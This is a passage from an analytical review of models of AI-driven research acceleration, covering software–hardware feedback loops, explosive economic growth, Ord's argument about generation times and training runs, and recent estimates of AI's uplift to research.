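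The condition depends on how much each technology would eventually improve if another improved by one per cent. Suppose AI does a share f of the research tasks in some sector, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. One per cent more AI labour then raises research effort by f per cent. By Jones's law, the sector's technology eventually improves by r·f per cent, where r is the sector's ratio of λ to β. If the sector is AI software and AI does all the research, the improvement is r per cent, and the condition for acceleration is the familiar r > 1.

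In an example with two sectors, software and hardware, r·f is 0.6 in each. If spending on chips is fixed, AI labour is proportional to software efficiency times hardware efficiency, so a one per cent improvement in either has the same effect on research.

| Eventual response | To 1% better software | To 1% better hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software improves by | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Hardware improves by | 0.6% | 0.6% |

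If hardware is fixed, a one per cent improvement in software leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36, then 0.22. The gains keep shrinking, and their total approaches 2.5 per cent. The same is true of hardware if software is fixed. But when both can respond, the first one per cent improves software and hardware by 0.6 per cent each. Together these raise AI labour by 1.2 per cent, which improves each technology by another 0.72 per cent, then 0.86, then 1.04, so progress accelerates.

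Each round here is 1.2 times as large as the one before. This factor is the dominant eigenvalue of the table, or matrix, of elasticities. In larger networks too, successive rounds of improvement eventually grow or shrink by a factor equal to the dominant eigenvalue. If it is below one, growth settles at a rate set by outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, but if it is above one, growth accelerates and has no steady rate.

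For two sectors, let a and d be the effects of software and hardware on themselves, and b and c their effects on each other. If a and d are both below one, the dominant eigenvalue exceeds one when

b·c > (1 − a)·(1 − d)

In the example, 0.36 is greater than 0.16.

Acceleration of this kind can be hard to notice at first. Suppose β is 0.5 in both sectors, and software and hardware both start at a level of 1 and grow equally fast. The growth rate of each is then proportional to its level raised to the power 0.1, so the growth rate doubles only after both technologies have improved about a thousandfold. If each initially grows by 50 per cent a year, continuously compounded, the first doubling of the growth rate takes ten years, the second takes five, and the third takes two and a half.

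For much of the first decade, the data would look like ordinary exponential growth. Physical limits also matter in this example, because hardware would have to become a thousand times better before the pace of progress doubled, and engineers might run out of improvements first.

### How much automation is enough

In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. We can see how so little automation in other sectors might be enough if we apply the two-sector rule to the estimates of returns to research in earlier sections.

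Hardware has had high returns to research. Jones reports a β of 0.2 for chip density, which gives an r of 5 when λ is one. Each percentage point of hardware research that AI takes over therefore adds 0.05 to hardware's response to AI labour.

Better hardware also helps software research in two ways, because it can run both more AI researchers and more experiments. Let α be labour's exponent in software research, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, and let r_S be the returns to software research when labour and compute grow together. If AI does all software research, one per cent better software eventually leads to a further α·r_S per cent. One per cent better hardware improves software by the full r_S per cent. If AI also does a share f of hardware research, growth accelerates when

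5f · r_S > (1 − α·r_S) · (1 − 5f)

| Source of software estimate | r_S | α | Software loop on fixed hardware | Share of hardware research AI must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and Whitfill, using OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 8% |
| Ho and Whitfill, using published papers | 1.89 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 3% |
| Davidson and Houlden's central values | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | None |

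In the first two rows, software progress would slow if hardware were fixed, but automating a small part of hardware research is enough to reverse the slowdown. If software stood still, AI would have to do more than 20 per cent of hardware research for hardware progress to accelerate.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 5 for returns to hardware research. If it were 2, the shares in the first two rows would rise to 21 and 8 per cent. The historical figure measures transistor density rather than computing power per dollar, and returns may fall as chips approach physical limits.

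The calculation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is one. If σ is 0.5 and AI does 5 per cent of the tasks in a sector, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort there by only 11 per cent, so automation fixed at 5 per cent could not sustain acceleration. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's capability condition requires the same for AI research.

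### Letting AI pay for its own growth

Davidson and colleagues call the links between software and hardware research a technological feedback loop, which can operate even if nobody spends more money. Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for further research.

Suppose AI labour equals software efficiency times hardware efficiency times spending on chips. If one per cent more AI labour eventually improves software by 0.5 per cent and hardware by 0.3 per cent, the technological loop has a strength of 0.8 and dies out, because 0.8 is below 1. But if the extra labour also raises income, and therefore spending on chips, by 0.3 per cent, the total strength is 1.1, which is above the threshold. The strengths can be added here because all three factors respond to the amount of AI labour.

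Cunningham and colleagues point out that the income can be a whole country's or a single company's. An AI company that earns more can buy more chips and data, and they think this is self-evidently already happening. Such a loop could accelerate AI progress long before economic growth visibly changed. However, they assume that one company's purchases barely affect prices. If every AI company tried to expand at once, chip prices would rise and the loop would weaken.

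*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives an extreme case of two loops reinforcing each other. In its model, output is proportional to capital, so one per cent more output can pay for one per cent more machines, which produce one per cent more output. This loop has a strength of exactly one, which gives steady growth. If production also generates data that make the machines slightly more productive, the combined strength exceeds one and output becomes infinite in finite time. Neither loop would have this effect alone.

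The same addition applies to the whole economy. In their review of the debate, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write output as

Y = A · K^d

where A is now the productivity of the whole economy and K stands for everything that investment can increase. The exponent d is the percentage rise in output when all of these inputs rise by one per cent. If a constant share of output goes into research and investment, growth accelerates when

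r + d > 1

For US productivity, r is only about 0.32, so ideas are hard to find. But d needs to exceed only 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Economists usually expect d to be close to one if K includes every physical input, because a second copy of every factory, with its workers, should produce as much as the first. Today investment cannot quickly produce more workers. AI that could replace them would let investment expand labour too, which would raise d. Economy-wide growth could therefore accelerate even if returns to research were far below what a software explosion requires.

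The word "explosive" has two meanings in this literature. Erdil and Besiroglu use it to mean that world output grows by more than 30 per cent in a year, about ten times the usual rate. Davidson and colleagues use it to mean that the growth rate keeps rising. Steady growth of 40 per cent a year would be explosive only in the first sense. Erdil and Besiroglu think growth above 30 per cent by 2100 is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They warn against high confidence either way, because the models have never been tested in such conditions.

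### Investment as a choice in GATE

Investors would respond to what AI could earn, so assuming that AI receives a fixed share of income is a simplification. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner invests more in AI when the future benefits justify giving up consumption today. The additional effective compute then automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment.

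In *GATE*, better software immediately makes every existing chip more useful, but a better chip design affects only newly made chips. If chips lose 30 per cent of their computing power a year to wear and obsolescence, and spending on replacements is constant, half of the gain from a better design takes 2.3 years to arrive. A hardware loop therefore works more slowly than the long-run elasticities imply.

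The default planner in *GATE* foresees the future perfectly and accounts for the benefits that research brings to everyone. Real investors do neither, and the model has optional settings that relax both assumptions. Uncertainty about what AI will be able to do discourages investment, as does the prospect that competitors will benefit from a company's discoveries.

Research in *GATE* depends on spending, with no separate term for AI labour. If a laboratory automated all its research but spent the same amount, software progress in the model would not speed up. AI speeds up research only by making society richer or investment more attractive, so *GATE* cannot represent an explosion that begins inside a laboratory before the economy changes. It also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI and shortages of training data. It is better suited to studying how investment spreads the effects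 of AI through the economy than to testing whether r exceeds one.

### Slow chip factories

*GATE* cites evidence that a chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. At that pace, the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation would allow only about three rounds of factory building, each paid for by the gains from the one before.

*GATE* represents such delays by making fast expansion expensive. Let x be the new computing power bought in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. With one of *GATE*'s two cost parameters set to one for simplicity, the cost relative to the normal price is

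[(1 + x)^χ − 1] / (χ·x)

The exponent χ determines how quickly costs rise, and *GATE* uses values above 2. The table takes χ as 3.

| New computing power bought in a year | Cost relative to the normal price |
| --- | --- |
| Half the existing stock | 1.6 times |
| Equal to the existing stock | 2.3 times |
| Three times the existing stock | 7 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that delays reduce growth but don't remove its cause. They report that spreading investment over a few years only slightly affects the growth rate. They note that China's economy sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached about 15 per cent. Reaching 30 per cent would require capital to expand twice as fast as in China's best years, but AI would help it expand.

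This is a reasonable reply for growth of 30 per cent a year, but delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose output is proportional to capital, and investment takes effect after two years on average, some of it sooner and some later. Continuously compounded growth of 30 per cent a year then falls to 21 per cent, and growth of 100 per cent falls to 50 per cent. A chip-based acceleration could still begin, but output would fall further and further behind its path in a model without delays. In the meantime, existing factories could make better-designed chips, and software could improve without new chips.

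Land and energy are less immediate limits. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on only about 1.5 per cent of the Earth's habitable land and could expand energy use about a thousandfold. If output needed land and energy in today's proportions, it could still grow about a hundredfold, which would take nearly 18 years at 30 per cent a year.

### Regulation

Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to work unsupervised in places such as courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that AI is easier to regulate because it needs so much computing. But they think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rules would have to hold across much of the world for decades. Any country that abandoned the rules would gain enormous economic and military advantages, and better algorithms would keep reducing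 the amount of hardware needed, making violations harder to detect.

Their main historical comparison is with Britain during the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s on. By the 1840s the policy had clearly failed, and the government repealed it.

The comparison is less convincing for chips. A factory that takes two years to build and needs specialised equipment is much harder to smuggle than a blueprint, so governments could slow the hardware loop more easily than the software loop. The argument about decades also matters less to a six-year forecast, because even a short delay could make the date wrong if acceleration came later.

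### Limited finance

More AI labour costs money, and people may be unwilling to give up enough consumption to pay for it. Erdil and Besiroglu test this objection with a model in which technology doesn't improve at all and society invests a share s of its output in AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if the cost of the hardware and electricity for one AI worker is at most

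$150,000 · s^(10/7)

They assume that an AI worker uses as much computation as a human brain. That much computation costs about $15,000 at the chip prices they use. The table shows how the required investment changes with this cost.

| Cost of one AI worker | Share of output that society must invest |
| --- | --- |
| $1,500 | 4% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $30,000 | 32% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

A share of 20 per cent is in line with past saving in Western countries and well below the rates in East Asia. So finance would not prevent explosive growth if the central estimate is right. But the estimate of the brain's computation could easily be ten times too low, and society would then have to invest everything it produced. Cheaper chips would help, since the price of a given amount of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall by a factor of 16 in a decade.

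The calculation also omits robots. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for a spot-welding industrial robot. Giving every AI worker one would raise the required investment from 20 to 83 per cent of output. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but finance is a bigger obstacle to automating physical work than to automating research. An AI company that wants more software researchers needs only chips, electricity and enough revenue to pay for them.

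## Why the time per AI generation matters: Ord's criticism of continuous models

Training new AI systems, like building chip factories, delays the effect of better AI on the speed of research. A company has to train each system before that system can help build the next one. The AI Futures Model now simulates this training delay, but most growth models still assume that AI improves continuously. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Ord argues that this simplification makes a finite-time singularity look much easier to reach than it is.

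### Acceleration without a singularity

With computing power fixed, Eth and Davidson's model of fully automated research reduces to

dA/dt = k · A^p

where k is a constant and p is 1 + λ − β. (Ord calls this exponent r, but it differs from the returns to software R&D.) Progress accelerates if p is above one, which is the same condition as r > 1. In this equation, acceleration always leads to a singularity. If k is one and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite at t = 1/(p − 1). The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, noted that lowering p towards one delays the singularity but never removes it. The date is t = 1 if p is 2, and t = 100 if p is 1.01.

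Other equations behave differently. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A), and there is a singularity only if that total is finite. Ord's main example of acceleration without one is

dA/dt = A · log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit. But it rises by the same amount with each doubling of A, so the time for the nth doubling is roughly proportional to 1/n. Like the doubling times of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months described earlier, these times have no finite sum, so A never reaches infinity.

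Growth of this kind can still be faster than growth that ends in a singularity. Suppose two technologies start at a level of 2 and initially grow by 69 per cent a year, continuously compounded. The first follows A · log A. The second follows the usual equation with p = 1.1 and becomes infinite after 14.4 years. After five years, the first has passed 10^44, while the second has reached about 140. The second overtakes the first only in the last instant before the singularity.

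Ord thinks A · log A could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of that number because they learn from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument more than twenty years earlier. But this relationship could easily fail if researchers duplicate work or ideas become harder to find. If AI improved continuously, Ord would consider the equation little more than an interesting footnote.

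### From continuous growth to generations

Many feedback loops work in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume of the feedback rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes them well enough. In AI development, the time for one trip round the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, can be months or years.

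Consider the equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1. Its solution is 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. Now suppose that improvements take effect only when a new system is ready, and that each generation takes one unit of time. Then

A of the next system = A + A²

and successive systems have levels of 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The next exceeds three million. Each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last, but A is finite at every date, because only finitely many generations have passed and each added a finite amount. The same is true however quickly the gains grow, provided that generation times never fall below some minimum.

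The table shows what happens with shorter generations, if the gain in each is A² multiplied by its length.

| Generation time | A at t = 0.5 | A at t = 1 | A at t = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 6.1 | More than 10^100 |
| Continuous change | 2 | Infinite | – |

Any fixed generation time prevents the singularity. But if generations are short compared with the time progress initially takes, A still becomes extremely large soon after the date when the continuous equation reaches infinity. Ord's criticism therefore matters more in practice when generations are long relative to the pace of research.

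Generation times may also shrink as AI improves. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth generation and ΔAₙ the gain in A that it brings. Ord proves that there is a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish by any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many generations.

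A singularity requires both that A grow without limit and that the generation times have a finite sum. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose each generation multiplies A by 2^A and the nth generation takes 1/n years. A grows extraordinarily fast, but there is no singularity because the times have no finite sum. If the nth generation instead adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 years, both conditions hold and a singularity occurs after about 100 years.

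A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't imply that new AI generations arrive faster. Suppose each generation takes six months, and three successive generations are 4, 16 and 256 times better than the ones before them. The average doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would approach zero, but there would still be only two generations a year.

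### Solomonoff's shrinking generations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built an early model in which AI labour speeds up progress in computing. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when people do the research, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. As computing gets cheaper, a constant budget buys more artificial researchers, who reduce the cost further.

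If the yearly budget initially buys enough computing to match the whole human research community, the number of researchers becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget, this takes about 11 years. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are no longer valid, but he still thought it very likely that there would be at least a hundredfold increase in those 11 years.

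Ord uses a simpler version to show the role of generation time. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ord credits Moravec with showing that even slower improvement would be enough. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, they take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit.

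These results require generations to become arbitrarily short. Suppose instead that none can take less than three months. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, 3 months and so on. After four years computers are 32 times as fast, instead of infinitely fast, and from then on their speed rises 16-fold every year. Growth has become exponential again, at a far higher rate than at the start.

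Ord thinks AI could follow a similar path. Progress would accelerate while automation shortened each generation, continue at a fast exponential rate once generation times stopped falling, and slow down as AI approached some limit. This assumes that each generation improves AI by a constant percentage. If the percentage gains keep growing, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, progress keeps accelerating even after generation times stop falling.

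### Training runs as a floor

AI development contains many feedback loops of different lengths. Replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better pre-training process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects those improvements to run out quickly unless the underlying model also changes. The length of training runs is therefore an obvious candidate for the minimum time per generation.

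Eth and Davidson had considered this objection in 2025 and replied that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if algorithms become 30 times as efficient, the company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. They argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero.

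Ord's theorem shows that this condition is too weak. Runs of 60, 45, 37.5, 33.75... days keep getting shorter but never fall below 30 days. If each run took a third as long as the last, infinitely many could fit into 90 days, but each would need another 30-fold gain in efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of the limits to software, 11 orders of magnitude, allows about seven such gains. Seven gains would shorten a two-month run to about 40 minutes, unless something else limited the run time first.

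Faster algorithmic progress would give companies a strong incentive to shorten training. Suppose a company needs its next model in three months. It can train for all three months with today's algorithms, or spend two months improving the algorithms and one month training. If the efficiency of algorithms doubles every month, the one-month run uses a third as much compute four times as efficiently, and produces the better model. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the one-month run uses its compute only 1.2 times as efficiently, so the three-month run is better. On these assumptions, the best training run lasts about 1.4 times as long as efficiency takes to double.

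Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much delay would remain. The first of its two calculations starts from an estimate that software must double about five times before research runs twice as fast. To halve the time for a whole generation, the company must also halve training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of progress then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes only about 20 per cent longer.

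Retraining has a larger effect when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number needed to two. Davidson and Houlden's later central values imply about 20 doublings, so one more would hardly matter. The calculation also assumes that a run needing half the compute can finish in half the time. If some training steps have to happen one after another, the delay could be much longer.

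Forethought also ran a simple simulation in which AI has just automated all AI research and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed for research to run twice as fast | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
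| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. In the version with retraining, the company spends half its compute on training and only half on research, which probably accounts for part of the delay.

The simulation gives a longer delay than the first calculation because in the simulation, training still takes 100 days when automation is complete, even though research is ten times faster by then. The first calculation assumes that companies shorten training gradually as research speeds up. Retraining would therefore cause the longest delay if full automation came suddenly. A company that had already cut its training runs to a month could avoid much of the delay.

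Software still reaches infinity in the simulation because the company trains its AI continuously, and the AI becomes more productive throughout training. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, Ord's theorem rules out such a singularity. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how much retraining would delay the early part of an explosion than about whether a singularity could occur.

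Forethought describes its analysis as rough. The analysis leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts and cheaper inference, so progress could be faster than the table shows. Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they accept that methods without long training runs might fail and that developers might not be able to keep shortening the runs for long.

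### What a forecast can still claim

Ord's criticism mainly affects forecasts that take the date of a singularity literally. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found a singularity within six years in one simulation, but no company could finish infinitely many AI generations in that time. Davidson and Houlden's forecast is less affected, because falling returns to research keep their simulation from reaching a singularity.

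Estimates of r also become weaker evidence about the long run. They cover returns to research only over the range observed so far, while a singularity depends on returns at every higher level and on how quickly generation times fall. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, though he still counts high returns as some evidence for one. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

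Progress could be dangerously fast without meeting either of Ord's conditions. If A grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. The continuous version of this pattern never reaches a singularity. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. Ord warns that AI capabilities might then outpace safety research and society's ability to respond.

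Ord's expectations are more moderate than the extreme cases he analyses. In a summary of an interview recorded in July 2026, Wiblin (2026) reports that Ord thinks AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with the emphasis on "probably".

### More labour or more intelligence

Ord also questions whether models of efficiency describe an intelligence explosion at all. If A measures efficiency, a thousandfold rise lets the same chips run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful. But he thinks the lack of models of growth in intelligence itself remains an important gap.

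Eth and Davidson count a gain in ability as extra workers, but this only partly fills this gap, because even unlimited computing might not produce AI that surpasses people at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and Ord suggests progress may stall on tasks where the quality of the work is hard to check.

Whether progress looks exponential or linear also depends on the scale, since the logarithm of A grows linearly when A grows exponentially. Switching to the logarithm doesn't change whether there is a singularity, because the logarithm of A becomes infinite if and only if A does.

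Some measures of ability, however, can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. An AI system that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its tasks completes about 100 tasks per mistake. If its error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, it completes about 1,000. If the error rate then reaches zero, the number of tasks per mistake becomes infinite, but accuracy has risen only from 99.9 to 100 per cent.

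METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project expects to become infinite eventually, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks a system completes per mistake. In Ord's view, an infinite time horizon would mean that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work METR tests, however long the task. It might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing power.

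## How strong the feedback loop is now: Cunningham and co-authors' calibration

Ord's conditions concern AI systems many generations from now. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether current AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating. They concluded that the feedback is probably still too weak, though it seems to be getting stronger. Their calculation needs three numbers, two of which come from historical trends. Nobody has measured the third directly.

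### Multiplying the links

The loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the three links' elasticities.

Suppose one per cent better algorithms raise capability by s per cent, and one per cent more capability raises research effort by e per cent. Better algorithms then raise effort by e·s per cent. Under Jones's law, this eventually improves algorithms by a further r·e·s per cent, where r is λ/β. Acceleration sustains itself if

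r · e · s > 1

Eth and Davidson's threshold is the special case in which AI does all the research and labour is the only input. Effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so e·s equals one and whether the threshold is met depends only on r.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. For example, Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

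The calibration measures capability in ECI points. In Epoch AI's data, one per cent more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which makes s equal to 6.5. That assumption may be wrong if the benefit of better algorithms depends on the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

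For r, Cunningham and co-authors use estimates that software efficiency, research staff and compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. Software has therefore improved as fast as research effort has grown, so r is 1. The condition becomes e > 1/6.5, so one more ECI point must add about 15 per cent to research effort to meet it.

On these figures, better software adds 6.5 · ln 3, or about 7, ECI points a year while research effort triples, so keeping progress on trend takes about 15 per cent more research effort for each point gained. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is reached when each point gained raises research effort by at least that much.

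### From a fourfold uplift to 9 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate e from reports of labour uplift. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, made them about four times as productive. If research effort rose fourfold over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, it rose by about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

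Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It is also an uplift to labour, and if labour has Ho and Whitfill's exponent of one-third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold. The calculation also combines figures from two different models, the uplift for Mythos Preview and the 16 points for Opus 4.8.

We repeat the calculation with different inputs in the table. The first row uses Cunningham and colleagues' inputs. The other rows are our own arithmetic, as are the loop strengths in every row.

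| Software progress per year | Rise in research effort over 16 points | Threshold per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 4 times | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 1.6 times | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 7% | 3% | 0.39 |

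Only the combination of Ho's estimate of tenfold software progress a year and the highest uplift crosses the threshold. The tenfold rate also fits badly with an s of 6.5, because together they imply that software alone adds 15 ECI points a year. Anthropic took more than a year to gain 16 points, and some of that gain presumably came from more training compute. If software does improve tenfold a year, each doubling probably adds fewer than 4.5 points, which would put the threshold above 7 per cent.

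However, the 9 per cent is an average, and e has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If uplift rose from 2 to 4 over only the latest four of the 16 points, each of those four would have raised it by about 17 per cent, continuously compounded. That is above the threshold, even though the average over all 16 is still 9 per cent.

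Another way to estimate e is from spending. Studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer imply that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. If running AI workers takes 10 per cent of a company's research budget, an extra point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. A point would add 15 per cent only if running AI workers took at least half the budget. These trade-off estimates are several years old and combine studies of different tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on AI workers.

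In an informal note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider e the most uncertain part of the loop and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much more researchers achieve with AI

The calibration is only as reliable as the evidence on uplift. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026. The survey had separate questions about how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The answers can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise do. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken much longer but hardly matters to the project.

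The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Value is closer to what the growth models mean by research effort. On one version of the question, the median value multiplier was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. Respondents expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027, a smaller percentage increase than in the previous year.

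These answers may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

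Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems but are becoming harder to run. As AI improves, participants must do more extra work when an experiment forbids them to use it. METR had selection problems in its experiment with software developers and is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

Anthropic's staff gave widely varying answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for not making clear what the fourfold figure means. METR guesses that staff estimated how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. This would overstate the gain, because without AI they would have skipped some of those tasks.

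Measures of activity have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. Anthropic also compared AI with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview's choice was better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. This is closer to a test of research taste, though it doesn't measure how much a whole project speeds up when the choices are better.

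In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI now finds coding agents much more useful, but it doesn't show how much they add to research. For example, if spending on them rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the research budget, and each input's growth counts in proportion to its share of spending, research effort would rise by only about 10 per cent.

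Rapid growth in AI labour could also raise the threshold. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress has not sped up to match, then r is below 1 and each ECI point must add more than 15 per cent to research effort to reach the threshold.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling of progress

Anthropic also looks for acceleration in the capabilities of its models. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. To test for this, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one straight line to the earlier scores of its best models and another to the later scores. Depending on where Anthropic placed the break, progress after it was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before it.

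Most of that range is above two, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. The researchers responsible for the main advances said they had no significant help from AI in making them. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but it gave the details only to external reviewers, so the public cannot check it. Staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major independent discoveries, but these contributions turned out to be smaller than they first seemed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The trend up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so it cannot show how much Mythos Preview will speed up work on its successors.

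Anthropic's other argument is about the progress multiplier, M, the overall speed-up of progress due to AI. Because research also needs compute, Anthropic estimates that a fourfold labour uplift gives an M below 2, and that an M of 2 would take an uplift of about 40. If M equals the uplift raised to a fixed power, that power is about 0.19. A fourfold uplift then gives an M of about 1.3. Ignoring duplicated work, a 1.3-fold rise in research effort over 16 ECI points is less than 2 per cent per point. Anthropic's conversion from uplift to M therefore implies a weaker feedback loop than any row of the table.

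The capability trend is a crude test because it depends on only a few models and on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks, and few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic was less confident that Mythos Preview fell below the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. A change in the trend also cannot show whether a speed-up is a one-time gain or self-sustaining acceleration.

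### Acceleration that stays narrow or soon stops

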